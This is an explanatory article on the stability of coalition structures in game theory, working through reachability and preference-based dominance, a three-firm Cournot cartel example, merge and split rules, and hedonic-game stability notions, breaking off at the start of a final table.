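# Deviation-proof stability of coalition structures: dominance by preference and reachability

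## What is a coalition structure, and why would players leave one?

Coalition formation is the part of game theory that studies how players, such as people, firms or countries, sort themselves into groups. Ray's *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* (2007) gives customs unions, cartels and environmental agreements as typical cases. Members of a group act together, and each group pursues its own interests. A division of the players into groups, called a coalition structure, may not last, because some players may prefer another division that they can reach. *Distributed Clustering for Multiuser Networks through Coalition Formation* (2017) defines a division as deviation-proof, or stable, when no other division is both preferred to it and reachable from it.

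A coalition is any non-empty set of players, so a single player counts as one. A coalition structure puts each player in exactly one coalition. The grand coalition contains all the players. Writers also use that name for the structure in which all the players are together, as *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (2025) does explicitly, and the double use is harmless. In the notation below, {12, 3} is the structure in which players 1 and 2 are together and player 3 is alone.

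Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, separate the question of whether the members of a group will keep to their agreement from the question of whether they will reach one at all. They assume that members will keep to it. So a cartel member who leaves does so openly, rather than signing the deal and then secretly overproducing. The coalition structure changes, and everyone else can respond.

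With three players there are seven coalitions but only five coalition structures: {123}, {1, 23}, {2, 13}, {12, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. We can count the five by asking who joins player 1. If nobody does, the other two can be together or apart, which gives two structures. If one player does, there are two choices of companion and the third player is alone, which gives two more. If both do, there is one. The same reasoning works for any number of players, and the totals are called the Bell numbers. OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers* gives 15 for four players, 52 for five, 4,140 for eight and 115,975 for ten. Ten players can form only 1,023 coalitions, so the rapid growth comes from the number of ways to combine them. Fifteen players have about 1.4 billion structures. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) puts the practical limit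 for checking every structure at roughly fifteen players.

### What the players get

Whether a player would want to leave depends on what he gets by staying and by leaving. The three common ways to assign payoffs differ in how much of the coalition structure affects a player's payoff.

The oldest is the characteristic function, which von Neumann and Morgenstern made the basis of cooperative game theory in 1944. In its simplest form, it gives each coalition S a single number v(S), the coalition's worth, which the members can split as they like. This worth depends only on who is in S, which is sensible when groups do not affect one another. Ray's example is a local public good. The residents of one place pay for something that only they use, so how people elsewhere organise themselves makes no difference to them.

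When outsiders affect what a coalition S can earn, it is unclear what number v(S) should be. The traditional answer is the amount that S can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Suppose two firms share a market, and each can produce enough to push the price down to cost. Each firm's guaranteed profit is then zero, yet no firm that broke off talks with its rival would expect the rival to ruin itself out of spite. Ray calls this result "clearly absurd". The traditional definition makes much more sense in zero-sum games, where hurting the other side and helping oneself are the same thing. Ray points out that more than 400 of the 740 pages in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book are about such games.

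A partition function, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, fixes this by letting a coalition's worth depend on the whole structure. It assigns a number v(S, π) to each coalition S in each structure π that contains it. These numbers usually come from an underlying game in which each coalition acts as a single player and chooses the joint action that is best for it, given what the other coalitions are doing. When every coalition does this at once, the coalitions are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own action. Their profits in that equilibrium are the values of the partition function. If v(S, π) never depends on π, the partition function reduces to a characteristic function.

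In hedonic games, which go back to Drèze and Greenberg in 1980, coalitions have no worth to divide, and each player ranks the coalitions he could belong to. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, motivate the model with a lecturer who has to split students into project groups and doesn't want them to keep asking to switch. In the version they study, a student puts a value on each of the others and adds up the values of the people in his group. Suppose Ann values Bob at 3 and Carl at −1. She gets 3 with Bob, 2 with both of them and 0 alone, so she would like Carl to leave but would rather stay with both than be alone. A hedonic player doesn't care how the players outside his coalition are arranged, so he prefers one structure to another exactly when he prefers his own coalition in it.

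Unlike the other two models, the partition function includes externalities, meaning that a player's payoff can depend on how the players outside his coalition are grouped. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, call externalities positive when a merger between two outside coalitions raises the worth of a third, and negative when it lowers it. Sandholm and colleagues trace negative externalities to conflicting goals and to shared resources, which outsiders may use up. Positive externalities often come from goals that partly overlap. For example, if two countries form a pact and cut their pollution, a third country also gets cleaner air without joining the pact.

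### Better for everyone, or better in total

Whether deviation-proof structures are any good is a separate question from whether they last, and there are two yardsticks for it. A structure is Pareto efficient when no other structure makes someone better off and no one worse off. Its total welfare is the sum of all the players' payoffs. With two players there are only two structures, so a small example is enough to pull the yardsticks apart:

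- Together, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 3, for a total of 6.
- Apart, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 1, for a total of 11.

Both structures are Pareto efficient, because moving from either one to the other hurts somebody, but only the second has the highest total welfare. A structure with the highest total must be Pareto efficient, since any change that helped someone and hurt no one would raise the total. Side payments bring the two criteria closer together. If player 1 could hand over 3 units after separating, the payoffs would be 7 and 4, and both players would be better off than they were together. Without such payments, Pareto-efficient structures can differ greatly in total welfare.

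Merging all players into the grand coalition can lower total welfare, even though a merged group could carry on doing whatever its parts did before. Sandholm and colleagues attribute this to drawbacks of merging itself, such as the effort of coordinating a large group or the risk of antitrust penalties. With externalities, a merged group may do worse than its parts did even without these drawbacks, because outsiders change their behaviour in response.

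The best-known test of whether players would leave is the core, which Gillies and Shapley formalised in 1953. A coalition blocks a proposed division of the grand coalition's earnings if its members could each get strictly more by leaving together. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. In a game without externalities this is unambiguous, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note, because a breakaway group knows what it is worth. With externalities, the group's worth depends on how the remaining players regroup, so each assumption about how they will do so defines its own core.

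### Three firms in one market

An example from Ray and Vohra illustrates all of this and is small enough to check by hand. Three identical firms sell the same product, which costs 2 per unit to make. The firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is 14 minus their total output. Economists call this a Cournot oligopoly. Firms in a coalition act as one firm and share its profit equally.

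Suppose a coalition produces q while the other coalitions together produce Q. The price is 14 − q − Q and the margin on each unit is 12 − q − Q, so the coalition's profit is

(12 − q − Q) × q.

For a given Q this is largest at q = (12 − Q)/2. Now let there be m coalitions. They all face the same problem, so in equilibrium they all produce the same amount, and Q is (m − 1)q. Putting that into the formula gives q = 12/(m + 1). Total output is then 12m/(m + 1), which leaves a margin of 12/(m + 1). Each coalition therefore earns

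12/(m + 1) × 12/(m + 1) = 144/(m + 1)².

In a given structure, a coalition's profit does not depend on its size, so a pair earns the same as a single firm and has to split it. With one coalition, the profit is 144/4 = 36, or 12 per firm. With two, each coalition earns 144/9 = 16, so the lone firm keeps 16 and each member of the pair gets 8. With three, each firm earns 144/16 = 9.

| Structure | Price | Profit per coalition | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Total |
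|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {123} | 8 | 36 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| {1, 23} | 6 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| {2, 13} | 6 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| {12, 3} | 6 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The grand coalition earns the most in total, but a firm would still leave it because its own profit rises from 12 to 16. In the cartel, each firm sells 2 units at a margin of 6. If firm 1 leaves, it sells 4 units and the margin drops to 4. The other two firms still sell 2 units each, so their profits fall from 12 to 8. Firm 1 gains by selling more, while the other firms bear most of the loss from the lower price.

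The temptation remains even if the three firms split their 36 unequally, because at least one of them would still get 12 or less, and that firm would do better with 16.

In the pair that remains, either member also does better by leaving, earning 9 instead of 8. Again, no other way of sharing would help, because the pair has only 16 to divide and its members would earn 18 in total if they separated. The merged pair earns less than its parts because of how the third firm responds. When all three firms are separate, each produces 3. If two merge and the third keeps producing 3, the pair does better by producing less than 6. The third firm then gains by expanding, and the process settles with the pair producing 4 and the outsider producing 4. The merger lowers each member's profit by 1 and raises the outsider's profit from 9 to 16, a large positive externality.

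The example also shows why this game needs a partition function. A firm on its own earns 16 if the other two are together and 9 if they are apart. Neither a characteristic function nor a hedonic ranking could record this difference, because the firm's own coalition is the same in both cases.

Four of the five structures are Pareto efficient. The exception is {1, 2, 3}, where all three firms would gain by moving to the grand coalition. In each structure with a pair, the lone firm gets its highest payoff across all the structures, so any change would hurt it. The grand coalition has the highest total welfare, 36. Both measures count only the firms' payoffs. They leave out the customers, who are not players in the game and pay 8 under the full cartel and 5 when the firms compete.

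Whether the even split of 12 each is in the core depends on what a firm expects the others to do if it leaves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos list the usual assumptions. If the others act to minimize its profit, the firm gets nothing by leaving, and if they break up into single firms, it gets 9, so in both cases it stays. If they remain together, it gets 16 and leaves. A pair has no reason to leave under any of these assumptions, because it has 24 inside the cartel and could earn at most 16 outside. But under the last assumption the core is empty, because any split would have to give each of the three firms at least 16, or 48 in total, and the cartel has only 36 to share.

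## When is a coalition structure deviation-proof?

A firm in the three-firm cartel gains by leaving if the other two can't stop it and would stay together afterwards. Whether the cartel is stable therefore depends on which moves the firms can make as well as on their payoffs. *Distributed Clustering for Multiuser Networks through Coalition Formation*, by Mochaourab, Jorswieck and Bengtsson, treats the two separately. It is written for engineers who want radio transmitters to sort themselves into groups that avoid interfering with one another, but its definition works for any kind of player.

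Let C be the current coalition structure and C′ another one. The definition uses two relations between them:

- C′ ← C means that C′ is reachable from C: some players can turn C into C′ with a single allowed deviation.
- C′ ≻ C means that C′ is preferred to C, under a rule that fixes whose payoffs count and how to compare them.

C′ dominates C, written C′ ≫ C, if the preference and reachability relations both hold between them. A structure is deviation-proof, or stable, if and only if no structure dominates it. Each relation is a set of ordered pairs of structures, and dominance is their intersection.

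Anyone who uses the definition has to fill in both relations. For preference, Mochaourab and colleagues suggest the Pareto order among a set T of players, typically the ones who deviate. Writing u_i(C) for player i's payoff in C, it holds when

u_i(C′) ≥ u_i(C) for every i in T, and u_j(C′) > u_j(C) for at least one j in T.

So no deviator loses and at least one gains. Players outside T cannot block the move, however much it hurts them. Ray and Vohra require every deviator to gain, which differs from this condition only when some deviator's payoff stays the same.

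Taking the intersection is slightly complicated because whether C′ is preferred depends on which group T is moving, and sometimes different groups could make the same change. *Absorbing sets in coalitional systems* (Inarra, Kuipers and Olaizola, 2001) gives an example with six players who start in the pairs {12, 34, 56} and end in {1, 23, 4, 5, 6}. Players 2 and 3 must both take part because they form the new pair. The pair 56 must also break up, and in this model either member can do that alone. The group that moves could therefore be players 2, 3 and 5, players 2, 3 and 6, or all four. The paper counts the new structure as dominating the old one if all the members of at least one such group gain.

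### Why both conditions are needed

Suppose the three firms can make two kinds of move. Any number of coalitions may merge if all their members agree, and a coalition may split if all its members agree. A cartel contract works like this if all its signatories must agree to cancel it.

If we drop the preference condition and keep reachability, no structure is stable. The grand coalition can split, and every other structure has at least two coalitions that can merge. The cartel would fail the test just because the firms could split up, even though each would then earn 9 instead of 12.

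If we drop reachability instead, there are no deviators, and it is unclear whose preferences should count. If one firm's preference is enough, again nothing is stable. Each firm most prefers to be alone facing a pair, which earns it 16, and only one firm at a time can have that, so some firm always prefers another structure. If a change needs the approval of all three firms, the test becomes Pareto efficiency, which {1, 23} passes. But firms 2 and 3 would each earn 9 instead of 8 if they ended their partnership, and they don't need firm 1's permission.

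### Abstract games

Coalition structures together with a dominance relation are an example of an abstract game, an older and more general concept. An abstract game consists of a set of states and a relation that records which states dominate which. The states can be anything, and the relation can be any in which no state dominates itself. Ray and Vohra note that in this formulation the limits on who can make which move are implicit in the dominance relation.

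The core of an abstract game is the set of states that no other state dominates. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) describes these as the outcomes from which "there is no tendency to move away". The core of a cooperative game is the case where the states are divisions of the grand coalition's earnings. Here the states are coalition structures, so the core is the set of deviation-proof structures. Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025) study this core in coalition formation problems with externalities and nearsighted players.

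Shenoy (1979), in *On Coalition Formation*, proposed a model in which the states are coalition structures. One structure dominates another if it contains a coalition R whose members all do better there. The definition does not restrict how the other players are rearranged. This is harmless when payoffs depend only on a player's own coalition, because R can form and the arrangement of the other players does not affect its members' payoffs.

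With externalities, Shenoy's dominance relation holds too easily. In the three-firm market, firm 2 is better off in {2, 13} than in {1, 23}, and it is a coalition by itself in {2, 13}, so {2, 13} dominates {1, 23} in Shenoy's sense. But firm 2 can't bring about {2, 13} just by leaving firm 3. Firm 1 would also have to give up a profit of 16 and join firm 3 for a profit of 8. If we apply Shenoy's relation to the whole game, every structure is dominated by another, so the core is empty. A separate reachability relation can exclude such moves.

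Mochaourab and colleagues credit their definition to two more recent works. One is *Coalitions, Agreements and Efficiency* (Diamantoudi and Xue, 2002), which studies games with externalities in which players care only about the coalition structure. It treats these as abstract games and lets any group deviate, whereas earlier work by Ray and Vohra restricted the deviations. It assumes farsighted players, while Mochaourab and colleagues assume nearsighted ones.

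The idea of building every change to a coalition structure from merges and splits comes from *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation* (Apt and Witzel, 2007). Players merge or split only if the result is preferred, and the preference relation can be any that satisfies a few general conditions. The paper's definition of stability is stricter than deviation-proofness. It requires the current structure's division of every group of players to be strictly better than any other division of that group. If two players get the same payoffs together as apart, both structures are deviation-proof because nobody gains by moving, but neither is stable in Apt and Witzel's sense because neither is strictly better than the other.

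They also assume that adding the same outside coalitions to both sides of a comparison never reverses it. The three-firm market violates this assumption. Firms 1 and 2 earn a total of 18 apart and 16 together, so by total profit they are better off apart. Adding firm 3's profit to both sides makes the totals 27 and 32, which reverses the comparison. The definition by Mochaourab and his co-authors doesn't need the assumption, because it compares whole structures and lets the deviators' payoffs depend on the whole structure.

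### Arrows between structures

We can draw each coalition structure as a point, with an arrow from it to every structure that dominates it. The arrows show where the players might go next, and the deviation-proof structures are the points with no arrow out. Shenoy calls this the transition digraph (short for "directed graph"). He also uses the domination digraph, which reverses the arrows, so the deviation-proof structures are the points with no arrow in.

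When the states are coalition structures, the graph is finite, with five points for three players. In the classical theory, the states are divisions of the grand coalition's worth, and the graph usually can't be drawn. *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes the same kind of graph for that case, with uncountably many points.

One of Shenoy's examples has two chemical companies and two fabricators that buy from them. Each company can team up with one fabricator or stay on its own, which allows seven structures. On their own, the four firms earn 25, 15, 75 and 100. If each company has a partner, the two partnerships earn 400 and 600 under one pairing, and 700 and 300 under the other. Shenoy uses a bargaining rule to limit how partners can share their profit, and finds that only these two structures have no arrow out. Both total 1,000, and there is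 no reason under the definition to expect one rather than the other.

### The three firms again

With three firms there are 20 ordered pairs of different structures. Free merging and unanimous splitting make 14 of these pairs possible as single moves. The other six lead from one structure with a pair to another, such as from {1, 23} to {2, 13}, and would take a split followed by a merger. The firms are identical, so the 14 moves fall into six types:

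| From | Move | Number of moves | Profits of the firms that must agree | Do they all agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | Two firms merge | 3 | Both go from 9 to 8 | No |
| {1, 2, 3} | All three merge | 1 | All go from 9 to 12 | Yes |
| A pair and a lone firm | The pair splits | 3 | Both go from 8 to 9 | Yes |
| A pair and a lone firm | The pair and the lone firm merge | 3 | The pair's members go from 8 to 12, the lone firm from 16 to 12 | No |
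| {123} | One firm separates from the other two | 3 | One goes from 12 to 16, two go from 12 to 8 | No |
| {123} | All three separate | 1 | All go from 12 to 9 | No |

That leaves four arrows, one from each of the three structures with a pair to {1, 2, 3} and one from {1, 2, 3} to {123}. The grand coalition has no arrow out, so it is the only stable structure. None of the moves leaves a deviator's profit unchanged, so the answer is the same whether every deviator has to gain or only one does.

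At the last step, each firm would still like to leave the cartel and earn 16, but the others veto its departure because it would cost each of them 4. If firms could leave without the others' consent, the cartel would not be stable.

In {12, 3}, firm 3 can veto a merger with the pair, but it can't stop the pair from breaking up, which would cut firm 3's profit from 16 to 9. Firms 1 and 2 would each gain only 1 from the break-up, going from 8 to 9. Because they are nearsighted, they consider only that gain and ignore the next move, a merger of all three firms, which would bring them 12 each.

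### Searching for a stable structure

Mochaourab and colleagues also give a generic procedure for finding a stable structure, which works with any choice of the two relations:

1. Start from some coalition structure C.
2. Find a structure C′ that is reachable from C.
3. If C′ is preferred to C, replace C with C′. Otherwise keep C.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no reachable structure is preferred to the current one, and output that structure.

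Suppose the three firms start in {12, 3}, from which they can reach two structures, and consider {123} first. Firms 1 and 2 are in favour, but firm 3 refuses because its payoff would drop from 16 to 12. They then consider {1, 2, 3}. Only firms 1 and 2 have to agree, and they do. From {1, 2, 3} there are four possible moves. The firms reject the three that would create a pair and accept the full merger. They then have to check all four ways of splitting the cartel before they know they can stop.

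This procedure needs no central planner. In the radio application, all the transmitters go through the reachable structures together in the same order. Each transmitter can work out its own payoff, so those involved in a move only have to tell each other yes or no. However, confirming stability requires checking every reachable structure, and there can be a great many when there are many players and the rules allow many moves. Whether the procedure ends depends on the dominance relation.

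The three firms end up in the grand coalition wherever they start. In other games the result can depend on the order in which players consider the moves. Inarra and colleagues have a three-player example with these payoffs:

| Structure | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| {12, 3} | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| {13, 2} | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| {1, 23} | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| {123} | 6 | 6 | 6 |

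Under the same rule of free merging and unanimous splits, suppose everyone starts alone. If the players first consider merging into the grand coalition, all three agree, and they stay because every split would hurt someone. If players 1 and 3 first consider forming a pair, they do so and stay in it, since either splitting or merging with player 2 would leave both worse off. Players 2 and 3 could also form a lasting pair. So three of the five structures are stable, and the procedure ends at whichever one the players reach first.

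Whether {12, 3} is stable depends on how we treat ties. If players 1 and 2 split, player 1 goes from 4 to 5 and player 2 stays at 4. Under the Pareto order the split goes ahead, so {12, 3} is unstable. If every deviator has to gain, the structure is stable.

Inarra and co-authors doubt that players who start alone would form the grand coalition here, because players 1 and 3 could get 9 each by pairing up instead of settling for 6. They therefore delete an arrow when some of the players who would follow it can do better by a move of their own. This changes where the players are likely to go, but not which structures are stable, because a structure loses an arrow only if it has a better one. In this example, {123} remains stable, although players who start alone no longer move to it.

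### Groupings and strategies

Game theorists have other tests of whether anyone would deviate, and the best known apply to strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can change its members' strategies in a way that benefits them all, given what the others do. A coalition-proof Nash equilibrium only has to withstand joint changes that are themselves safe from further deviation by some of the players who made them.

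In the three-firm market, a strategy is an amount to produce. The only Nash equilibrium is for each firm to produce 3. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because all three would gain by cutting back to 2 together, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium. But it is coalition-proof, because any one firm would want to produce 4 once the others had cut back to 2, and a deal between two firms to cut back would fail for the same reason.

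The test for groupings gives the opposite result under the rule used above. The structure {1, 2, 3}, where each firm produces 3, is not deviation-proof. The grand coalition is deviation-proof, although its members' outputs are not even a Nash equilibrium. This is because members of a coalition keep to their agreement, so the only deviations to consider are changes in coalition membership. Ray and Vohra set coalition-proof Nash equilibrium aside for a similar reason, calling it "purely non-cooperative".

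The two kinds of test can coincide if the strategic game is itself about forming groups. *Stable Partitions in a Model with Group-Dependent Feasible Sets* (Le Breton and Weber, 2003) uses two notions of stability for group structures that correspond to the Nash and strong Nash equilibria of an associated non-cooperative game.

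## Which structures can be reached, and who has to agree?

Two rules kept the three-firm cartel together: a coalition could split only if all its members agreed, and any number of coalitions could merge in one step. Other rules are just as plausible. Many contracts let a party leave on its own, and a merger may be easier to negotiate between two parties than among three. Changing the rules can change which structures are stable, even if every payoff stays the same.

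Ray and Vohra describe such rules by listing, for each pair of states x and y, the coalitions that are "effective" in moving from x to y, meaning that they have the power to make that change. If the list is empty, y is not reachable from x in one move. If a split needs everyone's agreement, only the three firms together are effective in moving from {123} to {1, 23}. If firms are free to leave, firm 1 is effective by itself. So {1, 23} is reachable under both rules, which differ only in who has to agree.

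### Kinds of move, and how many there are

*Distributed Clustering for Multiuser Networks through Coalition Formation* defines several kinds of move. In an individual move, one player leaves his coalition and joins another or becomes a coalition of one. In a group move, several players, possibly from different coalitions, form one new coalition while everyone else stays where they are. From {12, 34}, player 1 can move individually to {2, 134} or {1, 2, 34}, and players 1 and 3 can make a group move to {13, 2, 4}.

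The paper also defines two moves with a size limit q. A q-merge joins at least two and at most q coalitions into one, and a q-split divides one coalition into at least two and at most q parts. If there are k coalitions, the number of possible q-merges is

D(k, q) = C(k, 2) + C(k, 3) + … + C(k, q),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of k, and the sum stops at C(k, k) if q is larger than k. Seventeen players who all start alone can merge in pairs in 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 ways. Mergers of three add 680 more and mergers of four add 2,380, so there are 3,196 mergers of up to four.

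For splits, we need the number of ways to divide n players into exactly ℓ groups. This is a Stirling number of the second kind:

S(n, ℓ) = (1/ℓ!) × Σ (−1)^j × C(ℓ, j) × (ℓ − j)^n, summed over j from 0 to ℓ.

The sum counts the ways to fill ℓ labelled groups without leaving any empty, and dividing by ℓ! removes the labels. The number of q-splits of an n-player coalition is S(n, 2) + … + S(n, q). For two groups, the formula can be checked directly. Each of the 17 players joins one of two labelled groups, which gives 2^17 = 131,072 assignments. Two of these leave a group empty, and the rest count each split twice, so the grand coalition has 131,070 / 2 = 65,535 two-way splits.

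| Move | Starting point | Structures that 17 players can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Individual move | Grand coalition | 17 |
| Merge of two | Everyone alone | 136 |
| Merge of up to four | Everyone alone | 3,196 |
| Merge of any number | Everyone alone | 131,054 |
| Split into two | Grand coalition | 65,535 |
| Split into up to three | Grand coalition | 21,523,360 |
| Split into any number | Grand coalition | About 83 billion |

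For the same fixed limit q, there are many more splits than merges, and the gap widens as the number of players grows. The number of merges grows like a polynomial of degree q, but the number of two-way splits alone grows exponentially. With 34 players instead of 17, there are 561 pairwise merges and about 8.6 billion two-way splits.

A small q makes it practical to check whether a structure is stable, but it also makes stability easier to achieve, because the structure has to withstand fewer moves. For example, seventeen players may find none of the 136 pairwise merges attractive but still want to merge in threes.

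Mochaourab and colleagues compared these rules in a simulation of 17 radio links, averaged over 1,000 random draws of the network. All the links started alone. They did better when they could both merge coalitions and split them in two than when they could only merge. A larger q usually helped too, but required more checking. Individual moves led to smaller coalitions and worse performance. These results come from one radio network, and the researchers warn that it is hard to know in advance which rule will do best in a given application. To make sure that the process would end, the simulation also barred links from merging into a coalition that had already existed. The structures the links could reach therefore depended on their past moves as well as on the current structure.

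Mochaourab and colleagues use "nested deviation" for both merges and splits. The term can mislead readers familiar with Ray and Vohra's work, where the corresponding restricted case is internal blocking. In internal blocking, a group nested inside an existing coalition breaks off from it, which excludes merges. If only internal deviations were allowed, the three separate firms could never form a cartel, so {1, 2, 3} would be stable whatever the payoffs.

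Players may also be limited by whom they can meet, as in *Dynamics in Matching and Coalition Formation Games with Structural Constraints* by Hoefer, Vaz and Wagner. In one version, two people can become squash partners only if they are at most two steps apart in a network of friends and current partners. Forming one pair can therefore make others possible. If Ann starts playing with Bob, she comes within two steps of Bob's friend Carl, so she and Carl can then become partners.

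Size limits work differently because they can keep people in groups they would rather leave. Bullinger and colleagues mention hiking expeditions whose groups must have between four and seven members. A hiker can't join a group of seven or set off alone. If he leaves a group of four, the remaining three are too few. A selfish hiker might not care, but an organiser might forbid it, so the paper analyses both a rule that allows such departures and one that forbids them. Under either rule, a grouping can be stable even if some hikers would rather be alone, because no one is allowed to hike alone.

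### What happens to the players who stay behind

When one player leaves a group of three, the other two may stay together or separate. What they do doesn't matter to the player who leaves in a hedonic game, where players care only about their own coalition, but with externalities it can determine whether he leaves.

Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, proposed two rules, γ (gamma) and δ (delta), for a game in which every player names the coalition he wants to belong to. Under the gamma rule, a coalition forms only if all its members name it, and anyone whose coalition fails to form ends up alone. Under the delta rule, players who name the same coalition end up together, even if some of the people they named chose otherwise. Suppose players 1 and 2 both name {123} and player 3 names {23}. The gamma rule gives {1, 2, 3}, because player 3 did not agree to {123}, while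 the delta rule gives {12, 3}.

A structure is gamma-stable or delta-stable if no group of players can change the coalitions they name in a way that makes all of them strictly better off. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates both tests without the naming game. A group T leaves and arranges itself in any way it likes, and the coalitions that lose nobody stay as they are. Under gamma, the former partners of T's members all become singletons. Under delta, those who were together stay together. Abe's example starts from {123, 456, 78}, and players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair:

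- Under gamma, the result is {1, 2, 34, 5, 6, 78}.
- Under delta, the result is {12, 34, 56, 78}.

In the three-firm market, a firm stays in the cartel if the others would separate and leaves if they would remain together, so the gamma rule protects the cartel and the delta rule does not. More generally, when externalities are positive, a group that leaves does at least as well if the others stay together as it does if they break up. Any deviation that pays under gamma therefore also pays under delta. With negative externalities, the implication is reversed, and any deviation that pays under delta also pays under gamma.

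Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025) report in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* that Hart and Kurz justify gamma by arguing that a coalition rests on the agreement of all its members, so the agreement lapses when one of them withdraws. This argument fits a contract that names all its parties, but it is less convincing for a club or a trade association, which normally carries on when a member resigns.

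Another defence of the gamma rule rests on the remaining players' incentives. *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* argues that they will have an incentive to separate if players are farsighted, meaning that they care about where a sequence of moves ends, and coalitions can freely merge or break up. In the three-firm market, even nearsighted firms would separate, since each member of a pair earns more by leaving it. But the break-up is a further move, and a nearsighted firm 1 looks only at the 16 it gets immediately. The defence therefore works only if the break-up is part of the original move or if firm 1 looks ahead.

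Hart and Kurz also considered more cautious deviators, who allow for any rearrangement of the other players. Under α-stability (alpha), a group deviates only if it has one arrangement that makes all its members better off whatever the others do. Under β-stability (beta), the group needs only a good reply to each arrangement of the others, and the reply can differ from case to case. More cautious groups deviate less readily, so every gamma-stable or delta-stable structure is also beta-stable, and every beta-stable structure is alpha-stable. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, objects that all these rules rest on ad hoc assumptions about how outsiders react. Shenoy's dominance relation is the opposite extreme from alpha, because deviators can count on the arrangement of outsiders that suits them best.

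Which structures can be reached also depends on how the deviators may arrange themselves. Mochaourab and colleagues require them to form one coalition in a group move, while Hart and Kurz let them form several. Suppose four players are in {12, 34} and would all prefer {13, 24}. If they can form several coalitions in one move, they swap partners. If they can form only one, players 1 and 3 can pair up, but players 2 and 4 are then alone until they make their own move. Bonifacio and colleagues call a structure stable if no group can gain by forming one coalition, and say it is in the core if no group can gain even by forming several.

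### Defection functions

We can list the ways players can leave a structure instead of listing the structures they can reach. Apt and Radzik's *Stable partitions in coalitional games* does this with a defection function, which assigns a family of possible departures to each structure P. Each departure specifies which players leave and how they group themselves afterwards.

The motivating example is a set of shops that belong to several chains, each of which has a contract with one transport company. Some shops might drop this arrangement and share a company with the other shops in their city, so that the departing shops are grouped by city rather than by chain.

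Apt and Radzik study three defection functions:

- Any set of players can leave and group itself in any way.
- Only the set of all players can leave, but it can form any structure.
- The players can only merge whole coalitions or split existing ones, though they can do several of these things at once.

None of the three specifies what happens to players who don't take part. This doesn't matter in Apt and Radzik's setting, because a coalition's worth depends only on its members. With externalities, a defection function would also need something like the gamma or delta rule.

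Apt and Radzik judge whether a departure is attractive by comparing two totals. The first is the combined worth of the coalitions that the departing players would form. The second is the combined worth of the pieces into which P divides those same players. P is stable if no permitted departure makes the first total higher than the second. Under the function that lets only the whole set of players leave, the two totals are the total welfare of the new structure and of P, so the stable structures are those with the highest total welfare.

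When only some players leave, the comparison can count a structure as unstable even though those players would lose in total by leaving. Suppose each player is worth 2 alone, players 1 and 2 are worth 10 together, and players 2 and 3 are worth 5 together. In {12, 3}, players 1 and 2 share their 10 equally, so player 2 gets 5 and player 3 gets 2. If players 2 and 3 left to form a pair, their total would fall from 7 to 5. But the test compares the pair's 5 with the value of their pieces under the current structure, {2} and {3}, which are worth 2 each. Since 5 is more than 4, {12, 3} counts as unstable. This happens because the test leaves out what player 2 gains from being with player 1.

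### What counts as an improvement

Once we know which group can make a move, we need a rule for when it will. As before, the strict rule requires every deviator to gain, while the looser Pareto order lets some break even. *Stability in Online Coalition Formation* (Bullinger and Romen, 2023) defines the core of a hedonic game by the strict rule and the strict core by the Pareto order. More groups are willing to move under the Pareto order, so every structure in the strict core is also in the core.

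The better rule depends on what a tie means. If Ann would like to join Bob and Bob doesn't care either way, the Pareto order seems reasonable, because Ann could win him over by buying him a coffee. The strict rule is more sensible if the payoffs leave out the nuisance of moving.

A third possibility is to compare total payoffs. Apt and Witzel call this the utilitarian order, and they apply it only to the coalitions that take part in a merge or split. This makes sense if players can pay one another. In {12, 3}, the three firms earn 8, 8 and 16. Firm 3 refuses to join an equal-split cartel, which would pay it 12. But the cartel earns 36 in total, 4 more than the firms earn now. If firm 3 gets 17 and the others get 9.5 each, all three earn more than before.

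Whether a move is accepted also depends on whose total profit we use. When firms 1 and 2 dissolve their pair, their joint profit rises but the industry's falls, so a planner maximizing industry profit would reject a move that the two firms favor.

Apt and Witzel also show that comparing the earnings of coalitions and comparing those of individual players can give different results. Suppose every coalition earns 6, whatever its size, and shares it equally. The structures {1, 234} and {12, 34} each have two coalitions that earn 6, so a comparison of coalition earnings can't separate them. The players' payoffs are 6, 2, 2 and 2 in the first structure and 3 each in the second. Both sets of payoffs total 12, but the Nash order, which multiplies the payoffs and so tends to favour equal ones, ranks the second structure higher, by 81 to 48.

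Majority voting is another natural rule, but it can produce a cycle. Apt and Witzel give the example of three players with possible payoffs (2, 3, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 1). Two of the three players prefer the first set of payoffs to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

### Who can say no

When one player moves, he affects the members of the coalition he leaves and those of the coalition he joins. Bogomolnaia and Jackson's 2002 work on hedonic games includes stability notions that differ in who can block the move. Under Nash stability, nobody can. Under individual stability, the coalition he joins can. Under contractually individual stability, either coalition can. Later authors added contractual Nash stability, under which only the coalition he leaves can block the move. The table uses the definitions from Bullinger and colleagues.

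| A structure has this kind of stability if no such move exists | The mover | Members of the coalition he joins | Members of the coalition he leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Gains | No say | No say |
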